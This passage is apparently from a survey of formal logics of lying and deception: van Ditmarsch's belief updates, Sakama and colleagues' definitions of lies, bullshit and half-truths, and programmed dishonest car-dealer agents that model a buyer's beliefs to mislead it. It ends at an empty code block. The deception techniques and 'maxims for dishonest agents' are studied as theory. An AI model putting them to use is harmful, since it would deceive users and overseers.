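He suggests a much stronger precondition for a successful lie. The sender must believe ¬φ, the receiver must consider φ possible, and the two must commonly believe that the sender has a view on φ and the receiver has none. (They commonly believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on.) In the four-world model from the first section, all of these conditions hold when the dealer tells the buyer that the car is safe. On this account, the receiver's beliefs help determine whether a lie will succeed, but not whether a statement is a lie.

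The preconditions also leave out the intention to deceive, although van Ditmarsch includes it in his informal definition of lying. He compares this omission to the standard theory of belief revision, which describes how an agent absorbs new information but not why the agent found it acceptable. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) also note that logics whose only attitude is belief do not model intention. Whether a definition of lying needs an intention to deceive is a separate dispute.

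### The update

When i announces φ to j, the model changes as follows:

1. The sender i considers the same worlds possible as before.
2. The receiver j stops considering possible any world where i does not believe φ.

In symbols, let R_i and R_j be the sets of pairs (w, v) such that the agent considers v possible at w. If S is the set of all worlds and ⟦B_i φ⟧ is the set of worlds where i believes φ, the new relations are:

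R′_i = R_i and R′_j = R_j ∩ (S × ⟦B_i φ⟧)

The operation is the same for truthful, lying and bluffing announcements, which differ only in their preconditions. If the dealer says p, "the car is safe", the buyer keeps w1 and w3, where the dealer believes p, and drops w4:

| World | r (passed) | p (safe) | Dealer, before and after | Buyer before | Buyer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | w1 | w1, w3, w4 | w1, w3 |
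| w2 (actual) | true | false | w2 | w1, w3, w4 | w1, w3 |
| w3 | false | true | w3 | w1, w3, w4 | w1, w3 |
| w4 | false | false | w4 | w1, w3, w4 | w1, w3 |

The announcement is a lie because the dealer believes ¬p at w2. After it, four formulas hold there:

| Formula | Why it holds at w2 |
|---|---|
| B_i ¬p | The dealer still considers only w2 possible, and p is false there. |
| B_j p | The buyer considers w1 and w3 possible, and p is true at both. |
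| B_j B_i p | At w1 and w3, the dealer believes p. |
| B_i B_j p | The dealer considers only w2 possible, and the buyer believes p there. |

The buyer still has no opinion on r, because the car passed its inspection at w1 but not at w3.

The update must treat the two agents differently. In a simpler logic, the sender is not in the model, and an outside voice announces things to everyone. If we represented the dealer's lie as an outside voice falsely announcing that the dealer believes p, the dealer would also drop the worlds where it does not believe p, including w2. It would then have no possible worlds left, so it would believe everything, including its own lie.

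### Why the nested beliefs follow

Van Ditmarsch gives axioms that relate beliefs after a message to beliefs before it. If [lie φ]ψ means that ψ holds after i lies to j that φ, and [truth φ]ψ is the same for a truthful announcement, the axioms for lying are:

- [lie φ]B_j ψ ↔ (B_i ¬φ → B_j [truth φ]ψ)
- [lie φ]B_i ψ ↔ (B_i ¬φ → B_i [lie φ]ψ)

The buyer works out the consequences of a truthful announcement, while the dealer works out the consequences of a lie. The buyer reasons similarly to an observer under FIPA's property 5, who takes the sender to be sincere. But property 5 also applied to the sender, so a liar that noticed its own message had to believe it, whereas here the dealer can knowingly lie without contradiction.

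The first axiom also gives the exact condition for the buyer to believe the lie. Suppose the dealer believes ¬p and says p. The buyer then believes p if and only if it previously believed [truth p]p. A truthful announcement requires B_i p and doesn't change p, so [truth p]p amounts to B_i p → p. The condition is therefore:

B_j (B_i p → p)

The buyer must already have believed that if the dealer thinks the car is safe, it is safe. In the four-world model the buyer did, because the dealer is right at every world. If the buyer had also considered a world where the car is unsafe but the dealer thinks it is safe, it would have kept that world after the lie and believed that the dealer was sincere (B_j B_i p) without believing that the car was safe.

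The dealer can believe that its lie has worked (B_i B_j p) only if it already believed that the buyer considered it reliable about p, B_i B_j (B_i p → p). In the system of Panisson and colleagues, the programmer's prediction function takes the place of this belief. Van Ditmarsch also assumes that messages arrive instantly and without fail, so the dealer never has to wonder whether the buyer received the lie.

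The same calculation applies to the misleading truth. If the dealer says r, the buyer keeps only the worlds where the dealer believes r. Only w1 qualifies among the three worlds the buyer considered possible. The car is safe at w1 and the dealer believes so there, so all four formulas in the table above hold again. Either message leaves the agents with the same beliefs about the car's safety and about each other's view of it. The precondition distinguishes the two messages, because the dealer believes r but not p.

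Axioms like these let us remove the message operators from any formula one at a time until only ordinary belief formulas remain. In this logic, what agents believe after a sequence of lies therefore follows from what they believed beforehand. Van Ditmarsch uses this reduction to show that the logic is complete, meaning that its axioms and rules can prove every formula that holds in all the models. The proof works for models in general and for those that satisfy the two introspection axioms, but it fails for KD45 because a lie can make the receiver's beliefs inconsistent. Completeness is not evidence that a real buyer would update its beliefs this way.

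### Receivers that already disagree

Suppose the buyer has studied the car and considers only w4 possible, where the car failed its inspection and is unsafe. The dealer says that it is safe. At w4 the dealer does not believe p, so the buyer must drop w4 and no longer considers any world possible. The buyer then believes every statement, including both p and ¬p, because any statement is true at every world in an empty set. This violates axiom D. A true statement can also make the buyer's beliefs inconsistent if it contradicts a false belief.

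Van Ditmarsch describes the problem as hearing the opposite of what you believe, but under his definition the buyer's beliefs become inconsistent only if it is also sure that the dealer does not believe p (B_j ¬B_i p). If the buyer thinks the dealer might be mistaken, it keeps the worlds where the dealer wrongly thinks the car is safe. It then still believes that the car is unsafe and concludes that the dealer made an honest mistake.

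He also gives two kinds of receiver that stay consistent. A sceptical receiver rejects an announcement that contradicts its beliefs and otherwise accepts it as before. A revising receiver always accepts the announcement but gives up the beliefs that conflict with it. This is how each kind of buyer would respond if it initially considered only w4 possible:

| Buyer | Belief about the car afterwards | Belief about the dealer afterwards |
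|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Safe and unsafe | Everything |
| Sceptical | Unsafe | It lied |
| Revising | Safe | It was sincere |

The sceptical buyer concludes that the dealer lied, because the dealer believes ¬p at w4. If the buyer had believed beforehand that the dealer wrongly thought the car was safe, it would have concluded that the dealer was mistaken. Either conclusion can be wrong, since it depends on the buyer's beliefs about the dealer. A dealer that doesn't know what the buyer thinks of the car cannot tell whether the buyer has accepted the lie just from sending it.

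In the model, a receiver that can revise its beliefs ranks all the worlds it cannot rule out by plausibility. It believes whatever is true at the most plausible worlds and knows only what is true at all of them. When it hears an announcement, it ranks the worlds where the announcement is truthful first, those where it is a bluff second, and those where it is a lie last, keeping the previous order within each group. Van Ditmarsch puts lying last because it seems worse than bluffing, and a charitable listener assumes the best.

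Suppose the buyer cannot rule out any of the four worlds, but finds w4 the most plausible:

| Stage | Buyer's order, most plausible first | Buyer's belief about p |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | w4, w1, w3, w2 | ¬p |
| After the dealer says p | w1, w3, w4, w2 | p |
| After proof that the car is unsafe | w4, w2 | ¬p |

In the last row, the buyer has ruled out w1 and w3. The dealer believes ¬p at both remaining worlds, so the buyer now knows that the dealer lied. A credulous buyer would have ruled out w4 on hearing the lie and could not have considered it possible again.

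The logics for sceptical and revising receivers have complete axiomatisations too, and both keep beliefs consistent. The axioms for revision also need conditional beliefs, such as what the buyer would believe if the car turned out to be unsafe. Unlike the agents in the previous section, neither kind of receiver gradually becomes more confident in a claim when it is repeated.

Another option is to change the logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. In *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) add messages to such a logic. They use it to represent both lies and mistakes that leave an agent with contradictory information and later updates that resolve the contradiction. A buyer could record two conflicting reports about the car and decide between them later.

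### Lies about beliefs

The same update works when the message is about beliefs, but the receiver may not end up believing what it was told. For example, the dealer might say "the car is safe and you don't believe it", written p ∧ ¬B_j p. Philosophers call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who discussed how odd it is to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did".

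In the four-world model, the dealer believes p ∧ ¬B_j p at w1 and w3, so the buyer considers the same worlds possible as after the simple lie "the car is safe". The buyer now believes p and, by introspection, believes that it believes p, so it thinks that ¬B_j p has become false. In KD45, j cannot believe p ∧ ¬B_j p, because j would have to believe both B_j p and ¬B_j p. Van Ditmarsch therefore counts such a lie as successful if the receiver comes to believe p.

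FIPA's inform has no such allowance. Suppose a dealer believes the car is safe (p), and the buyer j has no opinion on p. The dealer may inform the buyer that p ∧ ¬B_j p, "the car is safe and you don't believe it is", because the buyer has no opinion on the whole statement either. But the rational effect of the message, B_j (p ∧ ¬B_j p), can't occur, because the buyer would have to believe the car is safe while also believing that it doesn't believe this.

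*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that joining two Moore sentences with "or" can remove the difficulty. Let p now mean that the brakes are new and q that the tyres are new. The buyer can believe (p ∧ ¬B_j p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬B_j q) if it believes that at least one of the two is new but has no belief about which.

Statements about the sender's own beliefs make lying hard to distinguish from bluffing. A dealer that has no belief about whether the car is safe is bluffing if it says "the car is safe". If it says "I believe the car is safe", it is lying, because by axiom 5 it believes that it has no such belief. Both messages have the same effect on the buyer. Van Ditmarsch would prefer to call both messages bluffs, and proposes removing the speaker's direct references to its own beliefs from a statement before classifying it.

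He also suggests that people may mind lies about beliefs less than lies about facts. In his example, two people both know that a colleague is getting divorced, and the first knows that the second knows. They have never discussed it, so the first says, "You may not know that X is having a divorce." The first person is lying about what the second might know, but the second is unlikely to object.

### The consecutive-numbers riddle

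In a puzzle that dates back to 1953, Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private. Both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, so Anne thinks Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks Anne has 2 or 4. They then have an honest conversation, in which each statement rules out some pairs (Anne's number first):

| Statement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| None yet | (0,1), (2,1), (2,3), (4,3), (4,5), … |
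| Anne: "I do not know your number." | (2,1), (2,3), (4,3), (4,5), … |
| Bill: "I do not know your number." | (2,3), (4,3), (4,5), … |
| Anne: "I know your number." | (2,3) |
| Bill: "I know your number." | (2,3) |

Anne's first statement rules out (0,1), because if she had 0 she would know that Bill had 1. If Bill had 1, he would then know that Anne had 2, so his reply rules out (2,1). Anne can now tell that he has 3, and when she says that she knows, Bill can tell that she has 2.

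Van Ditmarsch considers what happens if Anne lies by beginning with "I know your number". That would be true only if she had 0, but Bill has 3 and knows that she has 2 or 4, so he recognises the lie. Anne, who has 2, could not have been sure that he would, because he might have had 1. In that case he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

A sceptical Bill still considers both 2 and 4 possible, but the attempted lie gives him a reason to favour 2. If Anne had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and that her lie could not work. If she had 2, the lie would have had some chance of success. Bill's inference depends on what he thinks Anne believed about him.

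In the other version, Anne honestly says that she does not know, and Bill then lies by saying "I know your number". The conversation continues as follows:

1. Anne considers it possible that Bill has 1 or 3. After her first statement, he would know her number only if he had 1, so she believes that he has 1.
2. She says "I know your number", which is an honest mistake.
3. Bill had been unsure whether Anne had 2 or 4. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5 and would have recognised his lie, so he concludes that she has 2.

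Bill now knows Anne's number. His statement was a lie when he made it, but it has become true because Anne believed it.

### Lies that become true

Ågotnes and colleagues studied such changes more generally. In their logic the speaker is an outside voice, a lie is simply a false announcement, and receivers keep only the worlds where the announced statement is true. They classify statements by what happens to their truth value when someone announces them:

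| Name | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | true | true | p |
| Self-refuting | true | false | p ∧ ¬B_j p |
| True lie | false | true | p ∨ B_j p |
| Impossible lie | false | false | p |

A statement belongs to a type only if the change occurs in every case that starts with the given truth value. A statement can belong to two types. For example, p does because telling someone that the car is safe doesn't change whether it is safe.

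The true lie p ∨ B_j p means "the car is safe or you believe that it is". In the four-world model it is false at w2, because the car is unsafe and the buyer has no opinion. The dealer knows this and can tell it as a lie. The buyer keeps w1 and w3 and is deceived into believing that the car is safe. This belief makes the second half of the statement true, so the whole statement becomes true.

"You believe the car is safe" (B_j p) is also a true lie, but only in a degenerate sense. A buyer that doesn't believe p knows that it doesn't. If it accepts the statement, it has no possible worlds left and so believes everything, including p. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore pay more attention to true lies that the receiver considers possible beforehand. They found a test that identifies these from the form of the statement for one receiver, but found none for several.

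Some statements change their truth value again when the speaker repeats them. Ågotnes and colleagues proposed a classification of the possible patterns, and Yamada (2026) disproved and corrected it in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*. Successful statements stay true however often someone announces them. A statement that a lie has made true can become false again with repetition, but p ∨ B_j p stays true. With two or more receivers, even some impossible lies, which always remain false after one announcement, become true after more repetitions.

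A lie can also become true because the people who hear it act on it. Ågotnes and colleagues adapt a Chinese folktale in which Mei wants her friends Yingtai and Shanbo to come to a party. Each will come only if the other does, and neither is planning to. Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming, so both decide to go, and by going they make her false statements true. To model this, the logic needs private messages, which change one friend's beliefs without informing the other, and operations that change facts as well as beliefs.

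## When a message counts as a lie, as bullshit or as misleading

Under van Ditmarsch's precondition, a dealer lies if it says that the car is safe (p) while believing ¬p, whatever it hopes to achieve. Many philosophers require more. James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe that it is true. Philosophers have disputed every part of this definition, so anyone who formalizes it has to choose between their positions.

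### Must a lie be false, and must it aim to deceive?

The *Oxford English Dictionary* requires a lie to be a false statement, while the traditional definition requires only that the speaker think it false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask their prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied according to the traditional definition, although his statement was true and he didn't deceive the guards about where Gris was. He didn't lie by the dictionary's definition, but only because Gris happened to be in the cemetery.

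Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is more controversial. Suppose a witness is afraid of the defendant and gives testimony that she believes to be false, without wanting anyone to believe it. Non-Deceptionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls them, say that she is lying. Deceptionists think a lie must aim to deceive. Without this requirement, a novelist's sentences and an actor's lines would count as lies, so many Non-Deceptionists add another condition, for example that the speaker must be making a real assertion. As a possible compromise, Don Fallis mentions in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that even if some lies don't aim to deceive, the traditional definition may describe the type that mainly interests philosophers.

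Deceptionists also disagree about what the liar must intend. In one of Mahon's examples, a crime boss has secretly discovered that his henchman is a police informant, and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss can't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to believe that the boss does. Mahon therefore also considers a broader definition, under which a liar may intend to deceive either about the statement or about their own belief in it.

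The traditional definition is also hard to apply to software, because it requires the liar to address another person. According to the entry, you cannot lie to something you believe is not a person, such as a goldfish, a dog or a robot, though you can lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine. On this view, a dealer could lie to the buyer's owner through the buyer's program, but not to the program itself. Some philosophers reject this restriction, and the logicians discussed below ignore it.

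### Lies and bullshit in formulas

Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, gives two very simple definitions. If K_i φ means that i knows φ, they are:

- Lie: utters_i(φ) ∧ K_i ¬φ
- Bullshit: utters_i(φ) ∧ ¬K_i φ ∧ ¬K_i ¬φ

The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without concern for the truth. Neither formula includes a receiver or an intention.

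Because nobody can know a falsehood, these definitions classify some cases strangely. Gris was in the cemetery, so Ibbieta could not know that he wasn't, and by these formulas Ibbieta was bullshitting rather than lying. A dealer that says the car is safe, and wrongly believes it, is bullshitting too, because it knows neither p nor ¬p. Caminada later weakens knowledge to justified belief, which makes bullshit a matter of degree. An agent has a justified belief if it can defend its claim against objections.

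Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use belief instead of knowledge and add intention. In their logic, C_ij φ means that i communicates φ to j, and I_i φ means that i intends φ. Belief obeys KD45, and agents are never wrong about what they intend or have communicated. Their main definition of a lie follows the traditional one:

LIE_ij(φ) = C_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ

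For cases like the crime boss, they replace the last part with I_i B_j B_i φ. This definition first appeared in 2010, and it was the only modal-logic definition of lying Heidenreich reviewed that met all the traditional conditions. The frightened witness is not lying by this definition. She is not being sincere or bullshitting either, so the theory has no name for what she does.

Their formula for bullshit has the same condition as van Ditmarsch's bluffing:

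BS_ij(φ) = C_ij φ ∧ ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i ¬φ

Bullshit is intentional if the speaker i also intends the receiver j to believe φ, written I_i B_j φ. A salesperson on commission who praises a product without knowing anything about it wants the customer to believe the praise. A financial adviser who charges by the hour may not care which advice the client believes, as long as the adviser appears to be an expert. Caminada concludes that paying advisers by commission encourages lying and misleading, while paying them by the hour encourages bullshit.

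Sakama and colleagues prove that if i communicates φ and intends j to believe it, i is doing exactly one of three things: speaking sincerely, lying or intentionally bullshitting. A lie and a sincere statement are together a lie. Two statements that are each bullshit can also together be a lie. Suppose the dealer knows that one of two cars has faulty brakes, but not which one. If the dealer says separately that each car is safe, and intends the buyer to believe this, each statement is intentional bullshit. But the dealer believes that the two statements are not both true, so together they are a lie.

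None of these formulas requires the sender to have any belief about the receiver. A liar intends the receiver to believe φ, but can do so without knowing anything about the receiver's present opinions. This changes when the lie is a means to something else. In a lie about φ with the objective ψ, the sender wants the receiver to conclude ψ:

O-LIE_ij(φ, ψ) = C_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j ψ ∧ ¬B_i B_j ψ ∧ B_i B_j (φ → ψ)

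A woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes it. She wants him to believe that she can't talk, and expects him to draw that conclusion.

### Withholding information and telling half-truths

To withhold φ, the sender must believe φ, not communicate it, and intend the receiver not to believe it:

WI_ij(φ) = ¬C_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ I_i ¬B_j φ

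A half-truth is a sincere statement of φ that the sender uses to make the receiver believe something else, ψ, which the sender believes to be false:

HT_ij(φ, ψ) = C_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ I_i B_j φ ∧ ¬B_i B_j ψ ∧ B_i B_j (φ → ψ) ∧ B_i ¬ψ ∧ ¬C_ij ¬ψ ∧ I_i B_j ψ

In Sakama and colleagues' example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job. He expects her to conclude that his income is stable, but he knows that his employer is nearly bankrupt and doesn't tell her.

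The definitions compare as follows:

| Act | Sender's belief about the content | Sender's belief about the receiver | Sender's intention | Must the receiver be deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, with knowledge | K_i ¬φ | none | none | no |
| Bullshit, with knowledge | ¬K_i φ, ¬K_i ¬φ | none | none | no |
| Lie | B_i ¬φ | none | I_i B_j φ | no |
| Lie with objective ψ | B_i ¬φ | ¬B_i B_j ψ, B_i B_j (φ → ψ) | I_i B_j ψ | no |
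| Bullshit | ¬B_i φ, ¬B_i ¬φ | none | none, or I_i B_j φ | no |
| Withholding φ | B_i φ | none | I_i ¬B_j φ | no |
| Half-truth φ leading to ψ | B_i φ, B_i ¬ψ | ¬B_i B_j ψ, B_i B_j (φ → ψ) | I_i B_j φ, I_i B_j ψ | no |
| Deception by a lie | B_i ¬φ | none | I_i B_j φ | yes, into believing φ |
| Deception by a half-truth | B_i φ, B_i ¬ψ | ¬B_i B_j ψ, B_i B_j (φ → ψ) | I_i B_j φ, I_i B_j ψ | yes, into believing ψ |

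A program with no model of other agents' beliefs could therefore lie or bullshit, but it could not tell a half-truth.

### The dealer's true statement

The four-world model from the first section shows how a half-truth can meet every FIPA condition. In the actual world, w2, the car passed its inspection (r) but is not safe. The buyer considers w1, w3 and w4 possible. Suppose it finds w1 as likely as the other two together, so that it doesn't lean either way on r. The dealer now informs the buyer of r:

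| Condition | Required by | Why it holds at w2 |
|---|---|---|
| B_i r | FIPA and the half-truth | The dealer considers only w2 possible, and r is true there. |
| ¬B_i(Bif_j r ∨ Uif_j r) | FIPA | The dealer knows that the buyer has no opinion on r and no leaning. |
| B_i ¬p | the half-truth | p is false at w2. |
| ¬B_i B_j p | the half-truth | The buyer considers w4 possible, and p is false there. |
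| B_i B_j (r → p) | the half-truth | The conditional is true at w1, w3 and w4. |

The dealer has communicated r but not ¬p. As before, a buyer that accepts the message keeps only w1 and so believes p. The model does not represent intentions, so we have to add them separately. If the dealer intends the buyer to believe both r and p, the message is a half-truth.

Now suppose the buyer has no rule of thumb and considers all four worlds possible. After the same message it keeps w1 and w2, and the car is safe at only one of them, so it still has no opinion on p. The formula B_i B_j (r → p) was false from the start, and the message was not a half-truth.

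The dealer's beliefs and intentions can also vary while the buyer stays the same. In each of these cases the buyer does hold the rule of thumb, the dealer sincerely informs it of r, and it wrongly concludes p:

| Does the dealer believe that the buyer holds the rule? | Does it intend the buyer to believe p? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | It tells a half-truth. |
| yes | no | It foresees the buyer's mistake but doesn't aim at it. |
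| no | yes | It hopes for a mistake that it doesn't expect. |
| no | no | It misleads the buyer by accident. |

FIPA's conditions hold in all four cases. The second is the most debatable, because a dealer that lets a foreseeable mistake happen is partly to blame. But a definition that counted every foreseen false conclusion would be far too broad. Suppose the dealer knows that the buyer wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. When the buyer hears that the car passed, it will form the new, false belief "the car passed and Sydney is the capital". Under such a definition, the dealer would mislead the buyer whenever it told the buyer anything. The half-truth formula excludes this case because it requires the dealer to intend the false belief, and here the dealer does not.

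This also means FIPA could not solve the problem just by adding a condition about the receiver's conclusions to its definition of inform. It would need a condition on the sender's intentions, which are no easier for an outsider to check than beliefs.

### Conclusions that more information would cancel

Caminada points out that misleading by a truth usually depends on non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you will probably conclude that Tweety can fly, unless you also hear that Tweety is a penguin. A speaker who withholds that second fact leaves you with a wrong conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic you would only have fewer conclusions.

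Kornai's *Deception by default* gives a commercial example. A company's promotional video showed its truck moving along a highway. Viewers assumed that the engine was driving the truck, but gravity was moving it. The company said it had never claimed that the truck was moving under its own power.

The half-truth formula does not capture this kind of reasoning. Let d mean that the inspectors did not test the brakes. A real buyer would probably abandon its rule of thumb on hearing d. But in KD45, a buyer that believes r → p also believes (r ∧ d) → p, so a dealer that discloses both r and d is still telling a half-truth if it wants the buyer to believe p. Sakama and colleagues write that a half-truth combined with another sincere statement may stop being a half-truth, but in their logic it always remains one.

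Their 2010 formula, which Heidenreich reproduces, looks more like a default rule. The sender believes that the receiver will conclude p from r unless it believes ¬p:

B_i B_j (r ∧ ¬B_j ¬p → p)

But the definition also requires the sender to believe that the receiver does not believe ¬p. In KD45, a receiver who does not believe ¬p is aware of not believing it, and the two conditions together imply B_i B_j (r → p), so the exception makes no difference.

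Kornai doubts that any rule could prohibit misleading by omission. A rule can forbid false statements, but it can't require the whole truth, because there are infinitely many relevant facts. A recipe, for example, doesn't tell the cook to check the ingredients with a Geiger counter. A system that communicates with people needs to know what they take for granted, and it can use that knowledge to mislead them.

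### Mistakes, lucky lies and double bluffs

A dealer can also be wrong about the buyer's rule of thumb. If it believes that the buyer holds the rule and tries to exploit it, the message is a half-truth even if the buyer holds no such rule and concludes nothing. Sakama and colleagues would call this attempted deception. For successful deception they add an operator ⇒, where X ⇒ Y means that Y is a consequence of X:

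- Deception by a lie: LIE_ij(φ) ⇒ B_j φ
- Deception by a half-truth: HT_ij(φ, ψ) ⇒ B_j ψ

An earlier definition of deception by Barry O'Neill left out the causal link. It required only that i intend j to believe φ, that i believe ¬φ, and that j believe φ. By that definition, a dealer that had not yet spoken could have deceived a buyer who got the false belief from a mechanic.

Ibbieta's lie shows a gap in the newer formula. He believed his statement was false and intended the guards to believe it, so he lied. They believed it as a result, so under the formula he also deceived them. But the statement was true, and Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief. The formula therefore needs the further condition that the statement is false (¬φ). The guards' mistake was about what Ibbieta believed.

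Some kinds of misleading fit none of the definitions. Suppose the dealer thinks the buyer already believes that the car is safe, and mentions the inspection to keep the buyer from doubting this. This isn't a half-truth, because the formula requires ¬B_i B_j p.

A double bluff is another exception. In a joke that Mahon retells, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim accuses him of saying so to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk. Similarly, if the buyer assumes that everything the dealer says is false, the dealer can say truthfully that the car is unsafe and intend the buyer to conclude that it is safe. Under the formulas, this is a sincere statement. It is not a lie, because the dealer believes it, and it is not a half-truth, because the dealer would have to intend the buyer to believe both that the car is unsafe and that it is safe, which the logic doesn't allow.

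### Deliberate silence

The dealer is withholding ¬p if it says nothing about the car's safety so that the buyer won't find out that the car is unsafe, but not if it is silent because it is busy. Every lie also withholds the opposite of what the liar says, and every half-truth withholds the fact that would prevent the false conclusion.

Silence alone is not a lie on the traditional definition, because a liar must make a statement. But silence can count as a statement if a convention gives it a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a prospective juror in California who failed to raise his hand when questioned. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, if an agent protocol counted a seller's failure to reply by the deadline as a report of no faults, the seller could lie by not replying.

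Whether withholding information can deceive is also disputed. According to the abstract of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, philosophers disagree about whether a deceiver must aim to create a false belief or whether aiming to prevent a true one is enough. Under Sakama and colleagues' definition, deception requires a false belief, so a buyer that never thinks about the brakes is not deceived.

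Their formula for withholding φ with an objective ψ has a stranger consequence. It requires that the sender not already believe that the receiver believes ψ, and that it believe the following:

B_i (¬B_j φ → B_j ψ)

Suppose the dealer withholds the fault so that the buyer will think the car is safe. If the dealer is sure that the buyer doesn't know about the fault, it must also believe that the buyer already thinks the car is safe, which the definition rules out. Only a dealer that is unsure whether the buyer knows about the fault can meet the conditions. This is because the logic can't distinguish what the buyer believes now from what it will believe later.

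### Which form of dishonesty is worse?

Sakama and colleagues rank lying as the worst form of dishonesty, followed by bullshit, withholding and half-truths. They recommend six maxims to dishonest agents. Under three of them, an agent should lie, bullshit or withhold no more than it needs to. For example, if "the product is of high quality" is enough to make a customer buy, the salesperson should not add that it is valuable. Under the other three, an agent should never use a worse form of dishonesty when a milder one would work. Sakama and colleagues give practical reasons as well as moral ones, since a bigger lie is easier to detect and restricts what the liar can say afterwards. If agents are known to follow the maxims, one caught telling a half-truth may still deserve some trust, whereas a liar deserves none.

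A dealer that followed this advice would say that the car passed its inspection, not that it is safe, but in the four-world model the buyer ends up with the same false belief about its safety. Kornai reports that the philosopher Jennifer Saul denies that misleading is in general morally better than lying, and that C. F. Rees argues that lying is typically better. The ranking measures how far the sender's words depart from its beliefs, which may not match how much harm they do.

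Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, separate the classification of a message from its moral evaluation. They represent a message as utter(X, Y, N, inform(σ)), where X is the speaker, Y the addressee, N the round of the conversation and σ the content. The speaker has one belief base, and a second base records the facts. A message is honest if σ follows from the speaker's base, and true if it follows from the facts:

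| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Dishonest | erroneous lie | objective lie |

The program then applies causal rules to the speaker's beliefs to obtain the expected consequences of each message, and to the facts to obtain the actual ones. It is written in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming that handles rules with exceptions well.

They test it on a simplified version of *The Wall*, in which Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid and later that he is in the cemetery. The first statement is an objective lie and the second an erroneous lie. The moral theories come from a dispute of the 1790s, in which Benjamin Constant argued that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it and Immanuel Kant replied that honesty is an unconditional duty. Icard and colleagues add two versions of consequentialism, which judges actions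 by their results:

| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's duties, without exceptions | forbidden | forbidden |
| Honesty, except towards people who don't deserve the truth | permitted | permitted |
| Honesty, except where the truth would do more harm | permitted | permitted |
| Best expected consequences | permitted | permitted on its own, but not the best plan |
| Best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

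Kant's theory, as they formalise it, also forbids the honest answer, because it includes a duty not to enable a killing. Pablo believes that telling the guards what he takes to be the truth would lead to a killing, which counts as −4. He believes that if he sent them to the cemetery, they would find nobody and punish him, and harm to a person counts as −3. Saying Madrid has the best expected consequences, because he thinks he could escape while the guards search there.

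They also vary the story. If Pablo is talking to a friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon, the exception for people who don't deserve the truth no longer applies, but the exception for greater harm still does. In another variant, the guards really find Madrid credible. Icard and colleagues write that the theory of expected consequences then singles out the Madrid lie. But the theory uses only Pablo's beliefs, and he already thought the guards were ready to believe him, so the change can't affect its result.

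The program does not represent nested beliefs or an intention to deceive. It also assumes that the speaker believes anything missing from their belief base to be false, so it classifies bullshit as lying. Icard and colleagues acknowledge these limits. If the dealer tells the buyer that the car passed its inspection, the program would classify the message as an objective truth, which does not violate the duty of honesty. Under the two consequentialist theories, the message could still be wrong if the causal rules included the sale and a later accident, but an accidental misstatement with the same expected results would be just as wrong.

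## How a sender uses its model of the receiver to mislead

A dealer who wants to tell a half-truth needs a belief about how the buyer reasons, such as B_i B_j (r → p), and a way to use that belief to choose what to say. Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues programmed a dishonest car dealer in Jason, the AgentSpeak platform, for *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (2018). The dealer can lie to, bullshit or deceive the buyer. Deceiving the buyer means using its model of the buyer to cause a false belief that serves the dealer's own ends.

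The formal definition of deception in this program doesn't match the description in words. The definition requires the dealer to make a false statement, but in the text, the information the dealer gives the buyer can be true or false. A dealer that truthfully reports a passed inspection to make the buyer think the car is safe is deceiving according to the text, but not according to the formula.

The dealer also has only first-order theory of mind. It has beliefs about what the buyer believes about the car, but not about what the buyer thinks of it, so it can't consider whether the buyer is suspicious. Sarkadi and colleagues, who include everyone who created the 2018 program, later added that the dealer acts with complete certainty and doesn't simulate the buyer's mind to find the best deceptive action. They tried to correct both faults in their 2019 model, which uses the same car-sale scenario.

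### From a question to a decision to buy

Let p mean "the car is safe", as before, and let b mean "the buyer should buy the car". The dealer in the 2019 example believes ¬p and ¬b but wants the buyer to believe b. With simplified names, its model of the buyer contains these entries:

```
believes(buyer, inference(buy(car), safe(car))).
~believes(buyer, safe(car)).
~believes(buyer, ~safe(car)).
```

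The first entry means that the buyer would infer b from p. The other two mean that the buyer believes neither p nor ¬p. FIPA's inform does not require the sender to hold such a positive belief about the buyer's ignorance (B_i ¬Bif_j p).

The dealer could get the second entry from the buyer's question. Besides "believes", the notation has a predicate "desires", and Sarkadi and colleagues suggest a rule that if an agent desires to believe something, it doesn't believe it yet. To work out what the buyer will conclude from an answer, the dealer uses this rule, where ":-" means "if":

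```
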